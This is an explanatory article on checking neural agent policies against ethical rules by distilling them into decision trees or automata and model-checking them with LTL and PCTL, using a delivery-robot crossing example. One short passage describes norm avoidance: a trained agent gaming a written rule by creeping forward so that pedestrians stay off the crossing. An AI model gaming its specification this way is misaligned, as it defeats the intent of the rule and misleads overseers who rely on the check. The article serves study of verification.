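# Extracting decision trees and finite automata from neural policies to check ethical rules

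## Neural policies, surrogates and model checking

A neural policy is a trained neural network that chooses the actions of an agent, such as the turns of a delivery robot or the stops of a lift. These networks often work well, but their behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights at once, so it is hard to prove anything about what they will do in situations that nobody has tried. One way around this is to build a surrogate, a simpler object that imitates the original network, and prove things about the surrogate instead. The surrogate is usually a decision tree or a finite automaton. A model checker is then used for the proof. This is a program that checks every possible behaviour of a formal model to find out whether any of them breaks a stated rule. In most published work the rule is a safety or control requirement, but it can also be an ethical one, for instance that a machine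 may not put bystanders at risk to save time.

### A robot at a crossing

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot makes 200 decisions per trip, including one at each of 20 pedestrian crossings. Each crossing is occupied with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The robot can go or wait until the way is clear. Its sensor misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 cases. The ethical rule allows the robot to enter an occupied crossing on at most 1% of trips.

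The rule allows 1% rather than zero because the sensor sometimes misses people. Even a robot that waits whenever the sensor reports somebody will enter an occupied crossing with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 at each crossing. Over 20 crossings, this happens on 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰ of trips, or about 0.2%, which is a fifth of the allowance. A robot that never waits would enter an occupied crossing on 1 − 0.9²⁰ of trips, or about 88%.

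An average trip has two occupied crossings, so only about 2 of the 200 decisions are made in rule-relevant states, where the robot's action determines whether it keeps or breaks the rule.

### States, actions and chains

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next, for example "at crossing 7, pedestrian present, sensor reports a pedestrian". An action is something the agent can do, here go or wait. A policy is a function that assigns an action to each state, for example "wait if the sensor reports a pedestrian, otherwise go".

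The standard framework here is the Markov decision process. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, define it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) and a reward R(s) for each state. P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. For the robot, going at crossing 7 leads towards crossing 8, which will be occupied with probability 0.1. During training, the network learns to collect as much reward as it can. If it is rewarded only for fast deliveries, the rewards don't take the pedestrian into account.

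Fixing a policy π removes the agent's choices and turns the process into a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability P(s, π(s), s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′. This is called the policy's induced Markov chain. For the robot that obeys its sensor, a coarse chain has one state per crossing and one more for "has entered an occupied crossing". From each crossing, the chain moves to this bad state with probability 0.0001 and otherwise carries on. Building the chain requires an environment model, which describes how the world responds to actions.

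### Trees and automata

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of simple tests. *MAVIPER* (2022), a paper on policies for several interacting agents, uses trees in which each test compares one feature of the input with a cut-off value, and the tests together divide the input space into regions. A tree for the robot might need only two tests. If the next crossing is more than one metre away, the robot goes. Otherwise, it waits if the sensor's pedestrian score is above 0.5 and goes if not. Anyone can read off what such a tree does in every state, and a program can turn it into logical constraints.

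A tree of this sort has no memory, whereas a finite automaton has a limited amount. It consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, an alphabet of input symbols and a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. If the automaton is used to recognise strings, some of its states are accepting. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) uses the example of an automaton that rejects any string with three 0s in a row. Four states are enough: three track whether the input so far ends in no 0s, one or two, and the fourth is a rejecting state that the automaton never leaves. It accepts 10010 and rejects 000.

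Attaching an action to each state of an automaton turns it into a policy called a Moore machine. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) uses Moore machines to describe networks with memory. More generally, a finite-state controller is a policy that has a finite number of memory states and chooses its action from the memory state and the current observation. With two memory states, the robot could remember that it saw a pedestrian as it approached the crossing, and wait there even though a parked van now blocks its view.

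### Model checking and two logics

Testing samples a system's behaviour, whereas model checking covers all the behaviour of a formal model and compares it with a property written in logic. A small example is checking that no path through the coarse chain above reaches the bad state. The check fails because twenty paths reach it.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what must hold along a single run. Its main operators are G ("at every step"), F ("at some later step"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The formula `G (occupied -> !enter)` means that at every step, if the crossing ahead is occupied, the robot does not enter it. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. No policy that ever enters when the sensor reads clear can satisfy this formula, because there is always a possible run, however rare, in which the sensor misses somebody.

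Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express a bound on the probability of an event. The robot's rule becomes `P<=0.01 [ F<=200 violation ]`, which requires the probability of a violation within 200 steps to be at most 0.01. The number of steps, here 200, is called the horizon. The sensor-obeying robot passes because its probability of a violation is about 0.002.

### Ethics written as rules

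Researchers first applied model checking to machine ethics with agents whose ethical reasoning was written as explicit symbolic rules, not with neural networks. These rules were already in a form that a model checker could handle.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies model checking to a "consequence engine", a component that simulates the outcome of each action open to a robot and filters out the ethically worse ones, ranking harm to humans above harm to the robot. The model was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, a robot, and two humans who moved towards the hole with probability one half at each step. The checker established that the robot always reached its goal. It could not establish that no human ever fell in, because in some positions the hole lay between the robot and the person in danger. It did verify a conditional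 property for each human, written with the LTL operator for "always": if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen.

Dennis and colleagues then passed the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. It found that the first human never fell and the second fell with probability 0.71875. These figures apply only to the grid model. In earlier trials with small physical robots, the rescuer had saved at least one of two "humans" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their cruder environment, in which the robot could reach any square in one step. A model checker computes the consequences of a model without error, but it cannot detect whether the model represents the real environment poorly.

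The best-known result of this line concerns plans instead of single actions. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built an agent with a given ethical policy and proved that it chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical available. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes how this worked for unmanned aircraft. A planner proposed candidate plans, each annotated with the collisions or breaches of the Rules of the Air it would cause, and the agent ranked them by an ordering of the principles at stake. The model checker confirmed that whenever the agent picked a plan that violated a principle, every alternative was worse.

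The qualification about beliefs matters a good deal because the proof covers the ranking but not the planner or whatever supplies the notes, which is where learning is likely to come in. Several of the same researchers raised this problem soon afterwards in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, by Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, including Fisher, Slavkovik and Winfield (2017). They list learned behaviour among the limits of formal verification. Where software learns, they write, "we will need a symbolic representation of the learned content" before a proof of this kind can start. They expected the difficulty to be worst where a system learns new ethical principles or preferences.

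Work on explicit rules has continued. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes how Ghosh and Smith combined model checking with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in a study of an autonomous drone. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report to which Dennis and Fisher contributed, still describes a trade-off between symbolic systems, which are often easier to verify, and learned systems, which usually scale better.

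### Rules drawn out of networks

A method for extracting symbolic representations from networks had existed since the 1990s, but researchers had developed it for other purposes. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik wanted to help people understand what a network had learned. Their algorithm, TREPAN, queries the network as a black box and grows a decision tree from the answers. On four classification tasks, ranging from heart disease to votes in the US Congress, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. Craven and Shavlik called this share fidelity, a term still in use.

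Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), was an early application of tree extraction to a neural policy. It applied TREPAN to a network trained by reinforcement learning to run the lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. At each decision the network chose whether a car should stop or continue. A tree with just four internal nodes made the same choice in 89.4% to 91.9% of states, depending on the pattern of traffic. Most of the disagreements occurred where the network assigned both actions about the same value, so they would affect passengers little. This is less reassuring for an ethical rule, because a network whose rewards ignore pedestrians could assign almost equal value to going and waiting at an occupied crossing.

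Researchers have also extracted automata from recurrent networks, which carry a vector of numbers from one step to the next as memory. Omlin and Giles observed that these vectors form clusters in a well-trained network, and they treated the clusters as the states of an automaton. Their networks classified strings and did not control anything. Koul and colleagues applied the idea to policies two decades later, and for the video game Pong they extracted an automaton that played perfectly with 3 memory states and 10 distinct observations. Their purpose was again to understand the network.

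Bastani and colleagues used an algorithm named VIPER to train decision trees from neural policies so that they could verify the trees. They noted that earlier work on compressing models into trees had aimed at interpretability, not verification. For a toy version of Pong, they tried to prove that the tree never loses. The check found a case in which it did, and a slightly longer paddle removed it. They also verified the stability of a tree that balances a pole on a cart, and the robustness of another that plays the Atari version of Pong. These are all properties of control, not ethical rules. The tree also replaces the network as the controller, so the proofs apply directly to the system in use. If the network remained the controller, more work would be needed to show that the same properties hold for it.

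### The procedure in six steps

Together, the two traditions give a procedure for checking whether a network that nobody can read follows an ethical rule. For the crossing robot, it works as follows.

1. Write the rule as a formula. The limit of 1% of trips becomes the PCTL bound given above. Somebody also has to decide what the words in it mean, for example whether a person with one foot on the kerb makes a crossing occupied.

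2. Extract a surrogate. One runs the original network, records what it does in many states, and fits a decision tree to the records, or an automaton if the network has memory.

3. Measure fidelity, the share of states on which surrogate and network choose the same action. The figure means little unless the set of states comes with it. States from ordinary trips will include few occupied crossings, so the robot needs a separate figure for those.

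4. Check the surrogate. Together with the environment model, which holds the 0.1 for pedestrians and the 0.001 for the sensor, the surrogate yields an induced Markov chain, and the model checker computes the probability of a violation within the horizon.

5. Deal with any violation. If the bound fails, the checker can return a counterexample, a run or a set of states that shows how. One then puts the same states to the original network. If it also goes where it should wait, the fault is real. If it waits, the counterexample is spurious, and it is the surrogate that needs repair.

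6. Decide what a pass is worth. The step from "the surrogate satisfies the property" to a claim about the original network is known as transfer, and it needs an argument of its own, because the checker never touched the network. Suppose the surrogate enters an occupied crossing on 0.2% of trips. How often the network does so still depends on what it does at the occupied crossings where the two disagree.

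## Writing an ethical rule as a property that can be checked

In plain English, the rule for the delivery robot is that the robot should not drive onto a crossing while somebody is using it. Before a model checker can check this rule, somebody has to specify what its words refer to, what pattern over time it describes and how often the robot may break it.

### From a sentence to a formula

The smallest parts of a formula are its predicates, statements that are either true or false in each state. The crossing rule needs two. `occupied` is true when somebody is on the crossing ahead, and `enter` is true when the robot drives onto it. Each needs a definition that a program can compute. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses "counts-as" norms to tie abstract terms to concrete ones. In a driving example, moving within one metre of another object counts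 as unsafe. The robot's designers might likewise decide that anyone within one metre of the kerb counts as being on the crossing. The robot would then wait for people who are only chatting at the roadside, but with a narrower definition it would cut in front of people about to step out.

Next comes the pattern over time. If the rule is "never", the formula is

`G !(occupied & enter)`

which is equivalent to the LTL formula given earlier. A single trip can violate it, and does so at the moment the robot enters. Other duties have the pattern "always after". If the robot has stopped on a crossing and is blocking it, it should clear it within two steps: `G (blocking -> (X clear | X X clear))`. A single trip can violate this too. Without the deadline the formula would be `G (blocking -> F clear)`, and no recording of a trip could ever prove a violation, because the robot might still move off after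 the recording ends.

Since the sensor sometimes misses people, "never" is out of reach for this robot, and the rule needs the pattern "with probability at most p". In PCTL it becomes

`P<=0.01 [ F<=200 (occupied & enter) ]`

This is a property of the whole induced Markov chain, so no single trip can violate it. The formula allows the robot to enter an occupied crossing on up to one trip in a hundred. The horizon of 200 steps is also part of the rule. Without it, any robot that made deliveries forever with even a tiny risk per trip would be certain to enter an occupied crossing eventually, and would fail the check.

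The sensor limits how low the threshold can be. A robot that obeys its sensor still violates the rule on 0.2% of trips, so a limit of 0.1% would rule out this hardware. The limit of 1% is a choice. With two occupied crossings on an average trip, it lets the robot ignore about one pedestrian in 200, and a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day could violate the rule on ten of them and still pass. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, concede that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but answer that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of components and from a wider case for what is acceptable in a given use. For the robot, the failure rates account for 0.2 percentage points of the limit but don't explain why anyone should accept the other 0.8.

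### Consent and fairness

Suppose the robot photographs recipients as proof of delivery and may do so only with their consent. "No photo before consent" becomes

`(!photo U consent) | G !photo`

The first half forbids photos until the recipient consents. But the operator U also requires that consent eventually comes, so with the first half alone, a trip on which the recipient refused and the robot took no picture would count as a violation. The second half allows such trips. A single run violates the rule if the robot takes even one photo before consent.

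*Formal Raising* gives a simpler way to write such rules, by recording the permission in the state. The formula is `always (dangerous_action -> authorized)`, and a separate component makes `authorized` true only after a person has given valid authorisation. This form suits decision trees, which have no memory and can follow a consent rule only if their input records whether consent was given.

Consent also has to be valid, and people can withdraw it. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for systems that infer people's mental health from their financial data. Under these formulas, consent is valid only if the participant has the capacity to decide, is adequately informed and acts voluntarily. After a withdrawal, consent is invalid at every later time. Read literally, the withdrawal rule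 means that a participant who withdraws and later changes their mind can never validly consent again, which is probably unintended.

Adedeji and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check whether the formulas can all be true together. Z3 found a solution, but in it the system neither collects nor uses data. Similarly, the crossing robot can satisfy both the crossing rule and the photo rule by never leaving the depot. It therefore makes sense to also check that the robot makes its delivery, with a property such as `P>=0.95 [ F<=200 delivered ]`. Z3 also rejected every scenario that broke one of the rules, which confirms that the formulas exclude what they are meant to exclude. However, the test used no real data and no trained model.

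Fairness is harder to write down. One example is the rule that the robot should treat wheelchair users no worse than people on foot. A single trip cannot violate this rule, because the robot could cut off a wheelchair user once and still treat the two groups equally overall. The rule compares two probabilities, whereas PCTL, as Makarova and Abbas define it, compares one probability with a fixed interval. The checker can instead compute the probability of a violation from a state with a wheelchair user on the crossing, compute it again with a person on foot, and compare the results. This is better than setting the same limit of 1% of trips for each group, because if only one pedestrian in 50 uses a wheelchair, that limit would allow far worse treatment of each wheelchair user. Comparing the two probabilities is close to what the fairness literature calls demographic parity, one of several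 competing criteria. Adedeji and colleagues don't choose among these criteria. Their formula contains a single predicate, `Fair`, which is true if the system satisfies "a defined fairness criterion".

### Duties that follow a broken duty

An LTL or PCTL formula describes behaviour. It is true or false of what the robot does, and it has no separate place for what the robot ought to do. For a simple prohibition this hardly matters, since one can treat the formula as the norm and compare the behaviour with it. The difference becomes important when one duty arises from the breach of another, which logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation. A robot that has driven onto an occupied crossing ought to stop at once. With `bad` as shorthand for `occupied & enter`, one might try

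`G !bad & G (bad -> X stop)`

If the robot never enters an occupied crossing, it satisfies both halves. If it enters one, the first half is false, so the whole formula is false whether the robot stops or drives on. Without the first half, the formula's truth depends on whether the robot stops after entering, but nothing forbids it to enter. One can also check the halves separately, but then the formulas don't show that the second duty is a fallback for the first.

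Exceptions cause similar trouble. Neufeld's example is a traffic code that forbids drivers from proceeding at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. The exception can be written into an LTL formula by hand, but doing this for many interacting norms is error-prone. Neufeld considers LTL better suited to straightforward safety constraints than to legal or ethical norms.

### The drone and the playground

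Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a logic of obligation for agents that learn from rewards, called Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic. In their main example, a drone carries biohazardous material across a small grid to a hospital. The hospital is worth 10 points and every other square costs 1, so the drone does best by taking the shortest route. Each move succeeds with a probability of only 70%, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. The designers also want it to keep away from a children's playground:

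`⊗[α cstit: P>=0.75 [ G !playground ]]`

Here α is the drone. The inner part is an ordinary PCTL formula meaning that, with probability at least 0.75, the drone never flies over the playground. `cstit` means "sees to it that", and ⊗ turns this into "ought to see to it that".

Both operators refer to a tree of possible futures. The agent chooses an action at each branching point, and each complete path through the tree, called a history, has a numerical value. Each action leaves only some histories open. The agent sees to it that A if A is true in every history its action leaves open. It ought to see to it that A if every optimal action (one with the highest expected value) guarantees A.

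Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate this with an agent that can choose K1 or K2. K2 has an expected value of 7.5, and B is true in both histories that can follow it. K1 leads to a second choice, where the better option, K3, is worth 7 and makes A true. K2 is therefore optimal, and the agent ought to see to it that B. If K3 were worth 10 instead, K1 would be optimal, but it still wouldn't follow that the agent ought to see to it that A, because the agent might not choose K3 after choosing K1.

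This suits trained agents poorly, because their policies also cover later choices. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a strategic ought, written with `s-stit`. An optimal strategy takes an optimal action at every moment, and the agent has a strategic obligation to bring about A if every optimal strategy guarantees A. With K3 worth 10, the optimal strategy is K1 followed by K3, so the agent does have a strategic obligation to bring about A.

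Their algorithm checks a strategic obligation in two steps.

1. Value iteration, a standard method that updates the estimated long-run reward of each state until the estimates settle, finds the optimal policy of a Markov decision process. The algorithm then deletes all transitions that belong to other actions.

2. The remaining transitions form the policy's induced Markov chain, and the model checker Storm tests the PCTL formula on it.

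If several policies are equally good, a tie-breaking rule selects one. The definition requires all of them to satisfy the formula, but whether the check passes can depend on which one the algorithm selected.

The drone's reward-optimal policy avoids the playground with a probability close to zero, so the formula is false and the check fails. Oddly, in this logic that means the drone has, strictly speaking, no obligation to avoid the playground. Makarova and Abbas explain that an agent has an obligation if its optimal policy fulfils it, and meets that obligation if it actually acts optimally. Designers learn from a failed check that their reward does not produce the duty they intended.

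Makarova and Abbas respond by distinguishing an explicit reward for the agent's mission from an unwritten, implicit one for its duties. They suspect that some PCTL rules would require assigning values to whole histories rather than to individual states. Deciding which histories deserve a high value requires a logical description of good behaviour, but this logic was supposed to derive obligations from values, so the argument is circular, as they acknowledge. In practice they work with the PCTL part of the obligation, which one can test without settling where the duty comes from.

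Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do the same when they repair the drone. They adjust its policy until the drone avoids the playground with probability about 0.75, which lowers its expected utility from 142 to almost 120. The most careful policy would avoid the playground with probability 0.998. They picked 0.75 for the experiment and write that a real threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect the risk stakeholders will accept.

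The logic can also express a duty that arises when another is broken. In a variant of the example, the drone ought to reach a checkpoint at its next step with probability at least 0.7. If it slips north towards the playground instead, it has a second duty to return to its starting point with probability at least 0.6. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked the second duty by forcing the drone north and testing from there.

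### A test with 50,000 states

The drone's grid has fewer than 20 squares that matter. For a larger test, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used the cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. Their model was a DAC-MDP, a finite Markov decision process compiled from recorded runs of a system, with 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and more than 3 million transitions. They labelled the states by the angle of the pole and the position of the cart, each divided into fifths, and wrote 20 PCTL formulas. One of them requires the pole to stay in the middle fifth forever with probability at least 0.1.

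For the seven formulas with listed timings, checking a strategic obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on a computer with an older laptop processor. It took 47 to 63 seconds to check whether the agent had any strategy that would guarantee the formula. The obligations were probably quicker because deleting the unused actions leaves a chain with fewer than 200,000 transitions. These timings are good evidence that the method can handle models of a useful size, but not evidence about ethics, since the formulas concern angles and positions.

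The result is not evidence about a trained network either. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe DAC-MDPs as accurate abstractions of neural policies, but this experiment recorded its runs from a random policy, and the policy that Storm checked came from value iteration on the abstraction. A network trained on the same task could act differently. Suppose the crossing robot's reward includes a large penalty for entering an occupied crossing. The optimal policy then waits whenever the sensor reports somebody, and it passes the check with violations on 0.2% of trips. A network that ignores one reported pedestrian in ten would violate the rule on about 18% of trips, and the algorithm would still return a pass. To check the network's behaviour, one has to replace the first step with one that keeps, in each state, only the action chosen by the network or by a surrogate with known fidelity. Storm can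 then run as before.

### Building the rule into training

Makarova and Abbas build the rule into the search for a policy. They start from a policy that satisfies a PCTL rule and change its action in one state at a time. In the basic version, each change must increase the expected reward and keep the probability specified in the rule above its threshold. They prove that this process ends in a policy that no single permitted change can improve, although several changes together might. On a six-state model, the method got stuck in this way. Adding random exploration helped, but for the harder of two rules it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. The models are tiny, and the policies are tables, not neural networks.

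In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) instead describe violations in a temporal logic for finite runs and penalise the agent during training whenever it commits one. Their case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations and exceptions, so the deontic part of a rule can also be handled outside the formula. A Robohub article about a 2025 successor lists three drawbacks of this approach: designers have to tune the penalties by trial and error, new norms require retraining, and the optimal policy is not guaranteed to have the fewest violations. The successor treats each norm as a separate objective.

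*Formal Raising* proposes using formal ethical properties throughout a model's training, for example to generate training examples and feedback. So far, only a small program exists, which compares possible actions by the properties they violate, starting with the highest priority. If telling the truth would endanger a life and a lie would not, the program chooses the lie, because life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50. It still records the lie as a violation. If the priorities do not separate two actions, it reports that the rules leave the case undecided. The program takes the descriptions of the actions as input, including whether they endanger anyone.

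An agent trained against a written rule may learn to game it, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls norm avoidance. If `occupied` covers only people on the road surface, for example, the robot could learn to creep forward so that pedestrians stay on the kerb. Every crossing it enters would then be empty, so it would satisfy the formula on every trip.

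### The vocabulary problem

A checker can test a rule only if it can determine whether the rule's predicates are true in each state of the model. The robot's decision tree tests the distance to the crossing and the sensor's pedestrian score. These features determine whether the robot enters, but not whether the crossing is actually occupied, so the environment model has to supply that fact. Neither the tree nor the environment model represents consent. The problem is worse if the network reads camera images, because no single pixel corresponds to a predicate such as consent. A tree over pixels would test whether a particular pixel is brighter than some cut-off.

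In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work on agents with several temporal-logic tasks mostly relied on a known mapping from raw observations to the symbols in the formulas. They call this assumption unrealistic and train a network to learn the mapping. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) propose giving the authority that sets the rules its own set of features, separate from the agent's. For the delivery robot, these features could come from an app in which the recipient taps "yes" before the robot takes a photo. The predicate is then easy to compute, but a tap from somebody who is confused or under pressure is not valid consent. Adedeji and colleagues acknowledge that judging a participant's capacity may take a clinician, and that voluntariness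 can depend on the person's social situation.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured how much compliance depends on the predicates. A simulated robot arm pushed a cube across a three-by-three grid under a set of formal laws, one of which banned the cube from the centre cell unless a sign was green. When the planner received the cube's true position, the cube stayed entirely out of illegal cells in 93% of runs. When the same planner, under the same laws, used positions that a learned model predicted from camera images, the figure was 64.7%. Adding a safety margin around the cube raised the second figure to 88.7%.

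The errors also triggered duties that should not have applied. One law required the robot to move the cube out of the centre if it was there illegally. This contrary-to-duty obligation came into force 129 times, but in 68 of these cases the cube was not in the centre.

Even with perfect perception, the predicate "in the centre cell" has several reasonable definitions. It can refer to the middle of the cube or to its whole footprint, and it can apply along the cube's entire path or only where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under each definition, and compliance with the ban on the centre cell ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%.

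Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can compute predicates without a special sensor. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, used one called Gemma-4-31B to label images while training agents for multi-step tasks. On most tasks the agents did as well as with true labels. The exception was a simulated robot that had to close and lock a drawer and a window. It succeeded in 53% of attempts, against 97% with true labels, because the model often failed to recognise that the drawer and window were closed. Stronger models may do better, but the method works best for states that are visually unambiguous, and an image doesn't clearly show whether somebody has freely agreed to be photographed.

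### Where the moral judgement lies

One objection is that the moral judgement is made before the checker runs, by whoever chose one metre, 1% and the meaning of `consent`, and that the checker only does the computation. Published examples give this objection some support. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed research on ethical behaviour in learning agents and found that most papers do not state their ethical specification explicitly. A common example is a grid with forbidden areas, and the reviewers often found it hard to see what was specifically ethical about it. The drone's playground is open to the same criticism, because renaming it "puddle" would not change the formula or the result of the check.

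Advocates of formalisation can accept most of this. *Formal Raising* grants that formalisation exposes moral disagreement and cannot settle it. Their reply is that someone has to make the judgement anyway, and a formula lets others inspect it. A reward function also fixes a trade-off between fast deliveries and pedestrian safety, but it is hard to tell from the reward how many violations will result. A formula containing `P<=0.01` states the limit directly, so anyone can argue for 0.002 instead. A rule that nobody can consent again after a withdrawal is likewise easy to spot and correct in a formula. Waldner and colleagues would go further and have every rule come with its drafters' intended interpretation, so that others can audit the engineers' choices.

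This reply works better for thresholds than for predicates. A threshold is a number that readers can see in the formula. But if a trained classifier sets the value of `consent` or `occupied`, a network is again making part of the judgement, and the formula is only as open to inspection as that classifier. The robot's designers would therefore need to publish, next to the 1%, how often the `occupied` classifier misses a person on a crossing.

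## Distilling a policy into a decision tree

Once the rule is written as a formula, the next step is to build the surrogate that the checker will test. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains a tree as an ordinary classifier on a recording of the network's choices, with states as inputs and actions as labels. The tree can agree with the network on nearly all the recorded states and still drive badly.

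### Drifting away from the recording

The problem is that the tree's own actions determine which states come next. If the network always slows down five metres before a crossing, the recording contains no state in which the robot is one metre from a crossing at full speed. A tree that brakes slightly late will reach such a state, and its action there depends on which leaf the state falls into. If that action is wrong, the next state will be even less like the recorded ones.

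*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds this effect. Suppose a copy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. If a run lasts T steps and the penalty at each step is at most 1, the copy's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that mistake can affect. For a trip of 200 steps and ε = 0.001, the bound is 40, compared with 0.2 if mistakes did not compound.

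Recording more of the same behavior doesn't help. Ross and colleagues trained simple linear controllers, not trees, to steer a kart on a track floating in space. When they trained only on a human driver's laps, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, their expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a controller trained to copy it often stayed stuck when it ended up right next to one.

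### DAgger

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", trains a copy of the expert in rounds. In the first round, the expert is in control, and the algorithm fits a copy to its recorded states and actions. In each later round, the latest copy is in control, but the expert labels every visited state with the action it would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the earlier data and fits a new copy to all of it. If a tree brakes late and reaches the crossing at full speed, the network's choice in that state becomes part of the next tree's training data. After the last round, the algorithm returns the copy that performs best in validation. After 15 rounds, the controller no longer fell off the kart track.

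A network can easily label thousands of states, a tedious job for a human expert. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 trees, linear rules and small networks to larger trained networks. DAgger produced better policies than behavioural cloning on both classic control problems and simulated robots. The difference can be large. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021), small trees for Pong scored −7.6 when trained only on data from the network's own games, while the best methods scored a perfect 21.0.

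Aggregation also has a drawback if the aim is to learn about the network. Li and colleagues point out that it adds states to the training data that the network might never reach, and these affect the tree's structure. They measured a distance of 0.34 between the states visited by the tree and those visited by the network for a standard method with aggregation, and 0.09 for their own method, which uses only the network's games. A small tree for the robot might therefore use some of its few branches on full-speed approaches that the network never makes.

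With enough rounds, DAgger guarantees that the copy's extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate of the best possible copy on the pooled data, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. But if one mistake can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

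### VIPER step by step

VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, adapts DAgger to such costly mistakes. It uses the fact that many networks provide an estimate of how good each action is, as well as the action they prefer. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the network's policy from then on. V(s) is the total reward to expect from following the network's policy right away. The weight of a state is

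V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The weight is the amount of reward that the worst available action would lose. For a pole balanced on a cart, the weight is small when the pole is upright and still, and large when it is about to tip over, because one wrong push would then lose all later reward.

Each round of VIPER has four steps, and a fifth follows the last round.

1. Sample. Run the network in the first round, or the latest tree in later rounds, and label every visited state with the network's action.

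2. Aggregate. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.

3. Resample. Draw a new training set from the collection, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight.

4. Fit. Train a tree on this set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top down. At each node, CART looks for the feature and cut-off that best separate the actions. A common measure is the Gini index, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of examples with action k. The index is 0 if all examples in a group have the same action and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two.

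5. Select. Compare the trees from all rounds and keep the one that performs best.

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds with 10 sampled runs each. Some training methods produce a network that gives probabilities for actions but no Q-function. For these networks, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability as its Q-value, so a state has a high weight if the network gives one of the actions a very low probability.

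Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for a general version of the method, which they call Q-DAGGER. With high probability, one of the resulting policies π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε + Õ(1)

where π* is the network's policy, J is the expected total reward with its sign reversed, and ε is now the weighted training error. The last term is a constant up to logarithmic factors. The factor u has disappeared because the weights already account for how costly each mistake is. A copy that is accurate in the critical states therefore has a loss that grows only in proportion to T. However, the proof requires a convex loss, and the loss for decision trees is not convex. For VIPER itself, the bound explains the design but guarantees nothing.

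### When agreement favours the worse policy

Bastani and colleagues illustrate the weight with a row of states, like a corridor. In a version with a horizon of 30 steps, the agent starts in the middle. A prize of 29.5 points is nine steps to the right. Eight steps to the left, a side door leads to a prize of 30 points, and one step beyond the door is a dead end. The best policy is to go left eight times and then through the door.

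Suppose the copy can only be "always left" or "always right". "Always left" agrees with the best policy in nine of the ten states it passes through, but it misses the door and earns nothing. "Always right" disagrees in nine of its ten states but earns 29.5 points. Choosing the copy by agreement alone would therefore select "always left", the worse policy. Choosing by lost reward would select "always right", which loses about 0.02 points per time step, compared with 1 point for "always left".

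This is the right choice if the tree will replace the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended. It is less helpful for learning how the network behaves. "Always right" earns almost as much reward as the best policy but takes almost none of the same actions. If a rule prohibited entering the right half of the corridor, checking "always right" would give the wrong answer about a network that goes left.

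### Tree sizes on Pong

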